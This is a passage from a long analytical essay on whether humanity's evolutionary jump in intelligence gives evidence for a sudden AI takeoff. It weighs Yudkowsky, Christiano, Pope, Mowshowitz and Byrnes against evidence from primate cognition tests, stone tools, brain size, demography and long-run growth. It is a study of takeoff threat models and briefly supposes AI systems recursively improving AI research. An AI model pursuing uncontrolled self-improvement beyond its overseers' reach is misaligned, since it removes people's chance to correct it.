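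To show that the human jump was real, Soares points out that humans sharply changed the trend on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. These measures are useful in one respect, because they also apply to the birds and other animals that came before humans. But people first flew in the eighteenth century, long after the human brain reached its present form, so the change in trend is weak evidence that the brain's design alone caused it. Soares lists the replies he usually hears: that selection was not a very intelligent process, that humans were not so far above the trend, and that culture made the difference. He declines to argue with them there. The AI researcher Quintin Pope later developed the reply about culture.

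*Resources for Chapter 1*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the human case than Soares did in 2022. It argues that if humans crossed a threshold to general intelligence, AIs probably can too, but that nobody knows where the threshold lies. A model three or four times larger might be enough, like the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, or AI might need an entirely different architecture. The size comparison fits poorly with Yudkowsky's 2013 view that size was not the main difference between chimpanzee and human brains. Still, the passage claims only that a threshold is possible, and it gives no grounds for saying when AI will reach one.

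Critics of the book have noticed that it does little to defend a sudden leap. In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier says that fast takeoff gets two sentences in the introduction, although she thinks the book's conclusions depend on it. If AI improves continuously, people will have more than one chance to learn how to control it. She points out that recent progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's size and training to its performance. Yudkowsky also once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent considerable time in that range.

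The failed prediction is the stronger of her two points. Scaling laws mostly describe how a model's average error falls during training, and a smooth fall could still hide a sudden gain in a particular ability. But Yudkowsky's picture of design space leads quite naturally to the prediction that AI would pass quickly through the human range, and that prediction has turned out badly. He replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Steady progress need not be safe, either. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, says he never claimed that all will be well as long as trends in AI capabilities stay the same.

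### Whether few genes means a simple change

The argument about genes depends on how many changes count as few. About 240,000 generations of 25 years each have passed since the split from chimpanzees. If each change had a 3 per cent advantage and had to finish spreading before the next could start, there was time for some 270 of them in a row. A gene that helps only in the presence of another gene can't spread much until the other is common, and Yudkowsky used this kind of limit to explain why the human brain still looks like a large chimpanzee brain after so much selection. But changes that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time, so the total could be far larger. A couple of hundred steps that each build on the last, with many more alongside them, might not amount to a simple change in the design of a mind. Humans also didn't gain their new domains all at once, as *Homo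 erectus* probably had language but no mathematics.

Even a very small genetic change can be a complex change in design, because genes alter how a brain grows and the rest of the growing animal supplies most of the detail. Similarly, a programmer can add an impressive feature to a large program with one line, but only because that line uses thousands of others. Yudkowsky described human intelligence as the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. AI developers don't start with anything like a chimpanzee's brain, and in 2021 he said he mostly expected general AI to arrive long before anyone tried to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee. The human case is good evidence that a small addition can transform an ape, but much weaker evidence that one can transform a language model, because the two are designed so differently. Yudkowsky grants that language models may follow a somewhat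 smoother path.

It also matters whether someone is looking for the missing piece. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that starts working only after its builders learn about a particular training technique. Christiano agrees that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he doesn't think it happens at the leading edge, where researchers have already tried whatever promises an easy large gain.

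Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees already had perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and that humans added some ability to reflect on these. Suppose that general ability is the product of two scores, one for the older abilities and one for reflection, and that each can rise from 0 to 10. Evolution raises the first score by 1 per period for ten periods, then raises the second at the same rate. General ability stays at 0 for the first ten periods and climbs to 100 over the next ten. Developers who want general ability would divide their effort evenly between the two scores. They would reach 5 × 5 = 25 after ten periods and 100 after twenty, the same time as evolution, but without a sudden start.

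But if reflection does nothing until it is complete, the developers also see no benefit until period 20, when they get all of it at once. Aiming at generality makes progress smooth only if partial generality is possible and useful enough for someone to notice. *Homo erectus*, which Yudkowsky calls "a slightly worse human", suggests that partial generality is possible. It spread across much of the Old World with stone tools, so its abilities were evidently useful, but it never came close to farming or science. Christiano would expect AI companies to find a use for such a mind and keep improving it, while Yudkowsky would expect it to change very little before its successor arrived.

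## The case that the jump came from passing knowledge between generations

The third explanation is that the jump came more from people passing on their knowledge before they died than from changes in individual minds. People who lived 100,000 years ago were probably about as intelligent as people today, so most of the difference between them and us lies outside the brain. The brain may also explain less of the gap between humans and chimpanzees than Yudkowsky supposes.

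### Henrich's feedback loop

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that without the knowledge passed down to them, individual humans are not much more intelligent than apes. To the extent that people have become cleverer, he thinks it is because culture changed which genes helped them reproduce.

Suppose a band of early humans already knows how to cook, hunt and make a few special tools. A child who learns these skills quickly will eat better than a slow learner and probably raise more children, so genes for larger brains and better social learning spread. Later generations then forget less of what their elders knew and add more of their own. This gives the next children more to learn, which increases the advantage of learning quickly. Each round of this feedback takes many generations because it works through genes, but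 it also strengthens selection for learning in the next round.

The loop is hard to start. Brains use a lot of energy, and if an animal has to discover everything for itself, its brain soon reaches a size where growing larger wouldn't help enough to justify the extra energy. Selection will favour a larger brain only if there is plenty of know-how to learn from others, but building up that know-how takes large brains. Henrich thinks most species never get past this point.

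Henrich suspects that the loop started in our ancestors because they came down from the trees. On the ground, their hands were free, they could find tools that others had left behind, and they could watch one another more easily. Predators also drove them into larger groups, where some males did better by staying with one female than by fighting every rival. Children then grew up among more relatives, who could teach them and help feed them through a long childhood. Henrich calls this account speculative, and the loop could have started in some other way.

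All of this is consistent with Christiano's explanation, since the difficulty of starting the loop is one reason selection began to favor culture so late.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested a related idea, the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*. It holds that children have special social skills from an early age, that they use these skills to learn what their group knows, and that most other distinctively human abilities develop from this learning. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of those abilities. The rival hypothesis is that a larger brain improves all mental abilities, from memory to planning.

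If humans just have more general intelligence, children too young for school should be ahead of apes by a similar margin at everything. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should be about level with apes at tasks involving objects but already well ahead at social ones.

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward while an experimenter moved it between cups, choosing the larger of two quantities, and reaching something with a stick. The other six were social and included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

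On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each scored about 68 per cent, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 per cent and both kinds of ape between 33 and 36 per cent. The children were ahead on five of the six social tasks. On the physical tasks, they were better at judging, for example, which of two shaken cups held a reward, but the chimpanzees were better at using the stick, adding quantities, and following a reward when the cups changed places.

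This result fits the cultural hypothesis well, but the subjects' ages make it less conclusive. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Herrmann and colleagues chose very young children so that schooling would not affect the results, but a ten-year-old child would surely beat a ten-year-old chimpanzee at most of the physical tasks too. Under the cultural hypothesis, that later lead comes from what children learn from others. A brain that is better at everything but matures slowly would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The demonstrators were also human, which may have made the social tasks easier for children, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people.

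Later studies raise doubts about how much the tests can detect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, whose lineage split from that of the apes more than 20 million years ago. The monkeys did about as well as the great apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use, and at none of the social tasks. This could mean that social intelligence sped up only in the human line, as the cultural hypothesis would suggest. But if the tests barely distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, their failure to distinguish a chimpanzee from a toddler is weaker evidence that the two have similar abilities. Schmitt and colleagues warn that tests designed around human skills may understate both what other primates can do and how much they differ. *Ravens parallel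 great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, a 2020 study in the same tradition, found that ravens performed on a par with apes, and cites work in which bonobos performed like the other apes.

If social learning drives the evolution of intelligence, species with more chances to learn from one another should also have become better at solving problems alone. Sumatran orangutans have more of these chances than Bornean ones because they are more sociable in the wild. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems alone. This supports something like Henrich's loop, but the evidence comes from a single pair of species, which may differ for other reasons. It also suggests that culture and individual intelligence shouldn't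 be separated too sharply, because selection for one may improve the other.

Even if culture explains most of what adult humans can do, that leaves open how humans became so cultural, which MacLean (2016) treats as a separate question from how accumulated culture has shaped human thought. The experiments with toddlers bear mostly on how humans became so cultural, and they suggest that some inherited change in social ability came before culture accumulated. Yudkowsky could reply that this change was the small addition to an ape's mind that he meant.

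### What dies with each generation

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the cultural explanation to argue that AI will not repeat the human jump. He describes animal evolution as two kinds of learning, one inside the other. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, making billions of small adjustments. When the animal dies, almost all of that learning is lost. The species keeps only a slight change in how common certain genes are, and the next generation starts over.

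Human generations do the same, except that people pass some of what they learn to their children through culture. Because brains learn so much faster than genes change, passing on even a small part of this learning makes an enormous difference. Pope attributes the human jump to this rather than to a sudden improvement in the brain, which he thinks had been improving smoothly for a long time.

He supports this with a rough estimate. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

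The estimate assumes that an update to one brain is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection. Pope considers this cautious, since brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution does. But the two are hard to compare. A generation of selection acts on the genes of a whole species, while much of what a brain learns, such as how to walk, is something every child has to learn again. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, culture would still be a thousand times faster than evolution.

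A bigger problem for this argument is that, by these numbers, a species would need to save only about one update in a billion for its culture to keep pace with its genes. Many animals learn from one another, and they probably save more than that. If the blockage in passing on knowledge were all that held them back, several species should have made a similar jump in intelligence.

Pope has answered that the channels other animals use are already full. They give each generation a fixed head start, but the head start does not grow. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that each generation discovers 10 useful skills and hands on a share *f* of everything it knows. If *K* is the number of skills one generation has, the next has

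*K′* = *fK* + 10

and the total levels off at 10/(1 − *f*).

| Share handed on | Skills after 10 generations | Skills after 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 96 | 634 | 1,000 |

A species that passes on half of its knowledge to each new generation has a real culture, but that culture stops growing almost at once. If the species passes on 99 per cent, the same rate of discovery eventually builds up fifty times as much knowledge. The model therefore explains how many species can have traditions while only one has science, provided that humans lose much less knowledge between generations than other species do. It is uncertain whether this was true of early humans. Today's children are extremely good at learning from adults, but they descend from thousands of generations of people who already depended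 on culture, so this ability may be a result of the jump rather than its cause.

The decisive change may also have been the discovery of language rather than a gradual improvement in copying. Our ancestors may already have had brains that could absorb plenty from others, but no efficient way of putting it into words. Such a discovery could have come much more suddenly than better copying.

### Why this differs from short-sighted selection

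Christiano and Pope agree that the human case is a poor guide to AI, and that human achievements could have improved abruptly even if brains did not. But Christiano's explanation requires evolution to have neglected culture for a long time, while Pope's would work even if selection had favoured culture all along.

In the model, the number of skills apes can accumulate would shoot up late even if a breeder had aimed at culture from the start and improved it steadily. Suppose the breeder always picks the best teachers and imitators, so that the share of knowledge handed on rises by one percentage point per period. Going from 50 to 90 per cent takes 40 periods and raises the eventual limit from 20 skills to 100. The next nine periods raise it from 100 to 1,000.

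Christiano expects AI progress to be smooth because developers aim at useful abilities throughout. If Pope is right about what happened to humans, that aim doesn't guarantee smooth progress. It would depend on whether AI systems are losing a lot of learning that some future change could save.

### Why Pope expects no repeat in AI

Pope thinks they are not. A company puts most of its computing power into one large training run, in which everything the model learns accumulates in the same set of parameters. *A lens on the sharp left turn*, a 2025 post about the dispute, compares this to one continuous lifetime in summarising his view. To imitate evolution, a company would have to train millions of tiny models, delete each of them, and keep only a slight adjustment to their starting design. No developer would waste that much computing power.

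Companies usually train each new model from scratch, so what the old one learned is lost in a sense. But even reusing that training perfectly would save little, because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest. Pope adds that researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process as on the outer, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

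Language models also start with knowledge that early humans had to accumulate, because they are trained on a large part of what humanity has written. They therefore can't repeat the human step from inheriting almost no knowledge to inheriting a great deal of it, and developers have every reason to improve how well the models use it from the beginning.

However, a model could absorb the text of thousands of chemistry papers long before it could tell the sound ones from the poor ones, or combine two of them into a new result. If that ability came suddenly, the jump would be larger because the model could use existing science immediately, whereas early humans had capable brains for tens of thousands of years before there was much science to read. So the argument removes one cause of a jump but doesn't show that progress must be smooth.

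Pope argues that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should not use evolution to forecast AI at all. In his analogy, a carmaker run by "insane space clowns" uses landmines as hubcaps, and some of its cars explode. Other carmakers learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode.

He accepts that AI could still take off quickly in other ways. AI systems might come to do more AI research than people do, or they might collect new training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

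### Mowshowitz's reply

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed by gradual gains over millions of years. We would surely take that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the jump that did occur must be at least some reason to expect sudden progress. This is a sound objection to the words "no evidence". Pope could avoid it only by being certain of his explanation, and he can't be certain while questions about what changed in early humans remain unanswered.

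Mowshowitz also thinks the two fast routes Pope allows are much like culture. AI systems that improve AI research resemble people who work out how to teach others. AI systems that gather their own training data resemble people who decide what their children should learn. He sees no reason such a change could not speed up progress by orders of magnitude, especially if an AI as good as a human researcher could run quickly and in many copies. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so a takeoff lasting a few years would continue the pattern.

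He also thinks Pope's car analogy proves less than Pope believes. If the firm with landmines for hubcaps had come to dominate the market and, until recently, built the best cars in the world, we could learn something from its record about how car companies behave. Evolution is a similar case because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence before AI researchers began trying.

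Neither side has much more than intuition about the size of the effect. Pope's factor of 100,000 comes from assumed inputs, and Mowshowitz does not calculate how much faster AI would make research. Still, Mowshowitz's comparison with culture is a real difficulty for Pope, who admits that his own routes are "vaguely similar" to it. If AI systems begin to produce knowledge that improves their successors, we cannot infer how fast the new process can go from the fact that today's training wastes little computing power.

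### Learning that AI systems still lose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that Pope has described only one part of cultural progress. People have to produce ideas, pass them on, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those indefinitely. Language models pass on ideas very well, so Pope's argument covers that part. But someone who could repeat any textbook without ever noticing an error would not get science very far.

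Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them any new information. AI systems can do something similar when there is a perfect way to check their results. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, improved at chess by playing games in which the rules determined the winner, and other systems search for proofs that software can check. But people built up mathematics without such software, by relying on their sense of which ideas were plausible. They apply the same sense to economics or military strategy, where no perfect check exists.

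In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not yet do all of this to any significant degree. A person can permanently discard a belief they realise is wrong, and a scientific community can remove it from textbooks. A model could make such corrections only within a single stretch of text or during training. Byrnes thought models might have the full set of abilities within a year. He expected the change to take perhaps a couple of years, longer than a single training run.

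The best candidate for a blocked channel in AI is the one that would carry what a model learns in use to later conversations and other copies. Using a language model does not ordinarily change its parameters. If a model works out how a company's software behaves during a long conversation, that understanding is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it. Thousands of copies may be working on similar problems at once, without access to what the others have found. Pope's comparison with a continuous lifetime fits a model's training, but its later use looks more like his account of animals, with a great many short lives and very little knowledge passed between them.

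The blockage is far from complete. Some chatbots save notes and reread them in later conversations, users carry useful answers from one session to the next, and developers can train new models on selected work by old ones. In the discussion of Pope's essay, one reader asked whether models that reason at length before answering had brought back the nested learning he described. Another replied that training can adjust a model directly on the contents of its reasoning. Evolution could never adjust an animal's genes directly on what it had seen or thought. Models also keep what they learned in training when they start a new chain of reasoning, while a newborn animal starts without its parents' experience.

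Better memory could bring a large jump if AI systems' long projects regularly produce lessons that later projects have to rediscover, but only a small one if most conversations just apply what a model already knows. A lesson that one copy learned might reach all the others within minutes. Human culture has never spread knowledge that way, since every child still has to learn to read. But copying also spreads mistakes, so a system that saved everything without Byrnes's second ingredient, the ability to pick out good ideas, could become worse over time. Notes that a model rereads may help it in a familiar project without making it better at a new one, while changes to its parameters could help with both but might damage skills it already had. A series of modest improvements in memory would probably give developers some warning of a jump, unless the losses at each handover were already small.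 In that case, going by the model of the apes, the last few improvements could matter more than all the earlier ones.

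## Whether the change was abrupt, and by which measure

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about what caused the human jump, but they all assume there was one. The gap between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer is enormous, but its size doesn't tell us how long it took to open or when most of it opened. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that most of the gap opened late, between early humans and people today, as culture built up.

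Skulls, stone tools, traces of symbolic behaviour, and estimates of population and output all bear on the question, and they give quite different answers.

### Brain size

Average brain size can rise over time because each new species starts with a larger brain than the last and then stays the same, or because brains grow while a species exists. To find out which happened in hominins, Püschel and colleagues split the age of each of their 285 skulls into two numbers, the average age of skulls from its species and how much older or younger the skull is than that average. The average age should predict brain size if brains grew only when new species appeared, while the difference from the average should predict it if they grew within species.

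After allowing for body size, they found that brain size increased gradually within species. A species' later appearance did not in itself predict a larger brain, and neither did the number of times the family tree had branched before it appeared. The growth within species also sped up. Brains grew slowly in the early hominin *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals.

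The fossil data are quite uncertain. 184 of the skulls had no body mass estimate, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range known for the species. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 sets of these draws and 1,000 possible family trees. They also tried 24 versions of the statistical model, including some that merged doubtful species, and the main result held in all these analyses.

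Even with the acceleration, brain volume grew slowly. It rose from about 350 millilitres to about 1,500, which is a little over two doublings, or one every three million years since the split from chimpanzees. If all of that growth had happened in the last two million years, each doubling would still have taken almost a million years.

Neuron counts don't help much in judging whether the change was abrupt, because fossils don't preserve neurons. A modern human brain has about 86 billion, but any figure for *Homo erectus* is calculated from skull size. A graph of these estimates will therefore change slope wherever a graph of skull volume does.

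Brains can also change without growing. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reports that more modern frontal lobes appeared in *Homo erectus* some time after 1.7 million years ago, and that features like those of *Homo sapiens* followed in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. Yudkowsky could point to a change of this kind, since a small change in wiring might leave little trace in a skull. But the record of brain size shows no abrupt step that would support him.

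### Stone tools

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old. By about 2.9 million years ago, hominins were making Oldowan tools, which are mostly sharp flakes struck from a stone held in the hand. Acheulean hand-axes followed about 1.75 million years ago.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured how complicated stone tools were to make by counting the different techniques that went into each one. According to Scientific American, a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps.

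They also needed to know how many steps toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) explains that the researchers looked at the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the attempts of inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random. These took between one and six steps.

ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years* reports that the earliest tools, until 1.8 million years ago, took two to four steps to make. The maximum rose to seven over the next 1.2 million years, slightly above what people could do without cumulative culture. It reached 18 after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins were relying on cumulative culture by then, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

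This looks like a discontinuity by the definition used here. The maximum rose by three steps in 1.2 million years, so at that rate it would have risen by one or two in the next 600,000. It rose by 11, which would have taken 4.4 million years at the earlier rate.

But the last period is very long, and the most complicated tools may all come from near its end. Scientific American's most elaborate example is a blade from Finland that took 19 steps to make, one more than the maximum in the other reports, and is only about 10,000 years old. A maximum also tends to rise when archaeologists have more tools to examine. The study shows that tools became much more complicated at some point after 600,000 years ago, but comparing maxima can't show how suddenly this happened.

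The result also depends on what one counts. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts the layers of smaller tasks in a technique. Striking an Oldowan flake has four layers, and late Acheulean flaking has six because the toolmaker must first prepare the place where the blow will land. On this measure, the change looks like a modest improvement.

A simple tool doesn't prove that culture wasn't accumulating, either. *Complexity and technological evolution* distinguishes showing that inventions build on earlier ones from showing that they become more complex. Early toolmakers could have passed on better choices of stone, or better places to find it, without adding any steps to the toolmaking. They evidently passed on the basic skill, since *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the dated Oldowan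 sites of Africa long enough to suggest that toolmaking had ever died out there.

Other evidence points to the Middle Pleistocene. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes how toolmakers of that period began to fix stone points to wooden shafts. This can require an adhesive and is extremely hard to learn just by watching. But some of the innovations Key lists are much older. Hominins were making bone tools systematically by 1.5 million years ago, certainly using fire by 780,000 years ago, and building wooden structures by at least 400,000 years ago.

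New finds tend to make the change look more gradual, because they can move the first known appearance of a skill earlier but not later. Key estimates from the spacing of known sites that hominins began flaking stone on purpose about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest known tools.

### The revolution that may not have happened

Archaeologists once placed the decisive change much later. Cave paintings, carved figures and personal ornaments become common in Europe after about 45,000 years ago, when modern humans were arriving there. The archaeologist Richard Klein suggested that a genetic change around 50,000 years ago had given people fully modern minds. If he was right, a small change in the brain transformed human behaviour almost at once, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's account.

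In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the change seemed abrupt because researchers had looked mainly at Europe. In Africa, people had been making blades and bone tools, using pigment and moving materials over long distances tens of thousands of years earlier. These practices appeared at different places and times, which suggests that Africans assembled them gradually and later took them to other continents. Europe's record looks abrupt because the people who arrived there had already developed much of their culture.

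Later work mostly supports an African origin and a long build-up. Key describes stone points from southern Africa that were flaked on both faces between 77,000 and 70,000 years ago. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) judged what kind of teaching each of 103 Palaeolithic skills and customs would have needed to survive from one generation to the next. They think hominins could explain things to one another by 600,000 years ago, perhaps by combining gestures and speech, and they place a tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These estimates depend on judgements about how hard each skill would have been to learn, and they acknowledge that people who grew up with modern technology may misjudge this.

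Even so, Klein's late date may reflect a real increase in symbolic objects. Older objects are less likely to survive, which could make symbolic objects seem to become more common even if they didn't. But Colagè and d'Errico cite a test by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who concluded that the rapid increase after 45,000 years ago was real. Such an increase is compatible with McBrearty and Brooks's argument, because people may invent a custom long before it becomes common.

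A rise in symbolic objects is also weak evidence of a change in the mind. Colagè and d'Errico describe a study by Stibbard-Hawkes of present-day African foragers. These foragers have the same minds as everyone else, but they may leave few lasting symbols because they move often and use perishable materials. An archaeologist who found only their camps might conclude that they had little symbolic culture.

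### How more people could make the difference

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas offered an explanation based on population, which requires no change in the brain. They noted that many features of Europe's supposed revolution had appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 years ago and then disappeared. A genetic improvement should not have come and gone like this, but a fall in population could explain the loss.

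Their model extends one by Henrich. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. A large group is more likely to contain someone who improves on the teacher. If *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, *α* the amount by which a typical copy falls short, and *β* how widely the results vary, average skill changes in each generation by

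−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

If *α* is six times *β*, the two effects balance at about 227 people. In a group of 200, average skill falls by about 0.12*β* each generation, while in a group of 250 it rises by about 0.10*β*. A small difference in population therefore determines whether skill rises or falls, even though everyone in both groups learns equally well.

Powell and colleagues modelled many such groups exchanging members, and found that migration could partly substitute for a larger population. They then used genetic data to estimate how many people lived in each region. Europe at the time of its supposed revolution seems to have been about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa was when modern behaviour first appeared there.

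The match is encouraging, but genetic estimates of ancient populations are rough, and nobody knows how many people learned from one another. Better tools can also support more people, so population growth may have been partly a result of the change. The model also represents skill as a single quantity. When the parts of a technique depend closely on one another, a lucky change to one may spoil another, so having more people try might help less.

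If the explanation is right, it supports Pope's view more than Yudkowsky's, since it says skill starts to accumulate when groups grow or mix, without any change in individual minds. It would also give Christiano an example of people who could already learn from one another but gained little from it until their circumstances changed.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output has the advantage that we can in principle follow it from the Stone Age to the present. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson found that three periods of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit the estimates for the last two million years well. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times faster than in the one before.

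Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the doubling times. The last column of the table converts them to growth over a generation of 25 years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.008 per cent |
| Farming | 909 years | 1.9 per cent |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about sixteenfold |

The figure for industry implies growth of almost 12 per cent a year, about three times the world economy's growth rate in recent decades. The gap is probably because Hanson models industry as still held back by older and slower parts of the economy. He found that the change to farming was sharp because farming mostly replaced hunting, whereas the industrial revolution was smoother because industry worked alongside farming. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicted that within about a century the economy would move to a new growth mode, in five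 years or less, and then double every month or faster.

Hanson's figures cover two million years. The great changes in that period are farming and industry, which both came long after people had modern brains, and he suggests that capacity grew fairly smoothly throughout the hunting period. But the figures don't reach back to the split from chimpanzees. In the blog post, Hanson adds an earlier change, from primates to foragers, which he thinks was about as sudden as the later ones and sped up growth by a similar factor.

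The evidence for what happened before farming is thin. Hanson calls the data on the early periods "pretty poor". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that he relied mainly on figures from the economist Brad De Long, and that he was the first to study output over such a long time. With so little reliable data, a continuously accelerating curve may fit about as well as three separate growth modes. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built a mathematical model of long-run growth doubted that we can learn more from such models than from an informal argument, given how bad the data are. He also pointed out that any curve fits if one treats every departure from it as error.

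### When a faster process overtakes a slower one

One of these graphs can bend upward without anything new happening at that moment. If a total has two parts and the smaller one is growing faster, the total follows the slower part for a long time and then turns upward. Christiano thinks something like this happened with genes and culture, and that it will happen again when AI systems take over AI research from people.

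Suppose genes initially contribute 1,000 units of ability and their contribution doubles every million years, while culture initially contributes 1 unit and its contribution doubles every 50,000 years.

| Years | From genes | From culture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 250,000 | 1,189 | 32 | 1,221 |
| 500,000 | 1,414 | 1,024 | 2,438 |
| 750,000 | 1,682 | 32,768 | 34,450 |

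The total rises by 22 per cent in the first 250,000 years, doubles in the next 250,000, and grows fourteenfold in the third such period, although culture grows at the same rate throughout. The change therefore looks abrupt in the total but not in culture measured separately.

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano used this reasoning to argue against a very sudden takeoff. He said that culture should overtake evolution when the two are about equally fast, not when culture is already thousands of times faster. In the example, culture takes about 300,000 years to add as much per year as genes do. At that point it makes up only about 5 per cent of the total, which is growing at about twice its original rate. An observer would then have about 200,000 years' warning before culture became the larger part. Similarly, Christiano expects AI to double the speed of AI research before it can do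 anything more dramatic.

Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominid history intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He doubted that the comparison meant anything, and he didn't see how to measure the overall speed of AI research. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how much programs improve at Go each year. Both are reasonable measures of AI progress, but neither can be used to answer the question about hominids, because nobody has a common unit for brains and culture.

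### When feedback passes a threshold

Yudkowsky thinks the chain reaction in uranium described earlier is the better comparison. In the debate, he compared a pile of uranium with a multiplier of 0.999 per round to one with a multiplier of 1.001. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the first pile has 368 left after 1,000 rounds and the second has 2,717. After 10,000 rounds, the first almost certainly has none left, while the second has 22 million.

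Cultural knowledge could behave in the same way. In the previous section's model, a species that lost even 1 per cent of its skills in each generation eventually stopped adding to them. But if the surviving skills lead to new ones, every thousand skills could become 1,001 in the next generation, and the total could grow without limit. Yudkowsky thinks writing or science may have moved people past a threshold like this.

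A threshold of this kind makes the warning Christiano expects much less reassuring. Yudkowsky said that a nuclear pile almost able to sustain a reaction did precede the first one that could, but only by an hour. Christiano replied that if an AI could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier system should have been able to do the same in a month, and that system would have taken off first. His reply works if developers have been improving their systems in small steps and trying each one out, but not if a single step takes them from well below the threshold to well above it.

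Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself make a change abrupt, because the speed also depends on how long each round takes. A round takes a tiny fraction of a second in uranium but about 25 years when parents teach their children. With a multiplier of 1.001 per round, a culture past the threshold would seem unchanged for a long time, since 10,000 generations would take 250,000 years. AI could have much shorter rounds, so the human record is a poor guide to how long a similar change would take in machines.

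### What the dates can tell apart

These two accounts differ on how fast culture was growing before the bend. If it simply overtook a slower process, it should already have been growing at its later rate. If it crossed a threshold, it should have been not growing at all, or losing skills about as fast as it gained them.

Hanson's figures support the first account, at least for the arrival of farming. Output was already growing by 0.008 per cent a generation during the hunting period, so the multiplier was slightly above one long before farming raised it to about 1.019. But Hanson assumes steady growth within each mode, so the curve provides little if any independent evidence that growth was steady.

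The tools fit a threshold somewhat better, because the growth in their complexity sped up. Their maximum complexity rose from four steps to seven in 1.2 million years, a rate that would double it every 1.5 million years. After that it doubled about every 440,000 years. But the number of steps is only a rough measure of what a toolmaker knew, and a threefold increase in the growth rate is far smaller than the change that going from 0.999 to 1.001 would eventually produce.

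The best evidence for a threshold is that people in southern Africa seem to have gained modern habits and then lost them. A culture close to the threshold could gain or lose skills as its population changed, while one well above it should rarely lose so much. The Oldowan shows no such losses, perhaps because its tools were simple enough for almost any group to keep making them.

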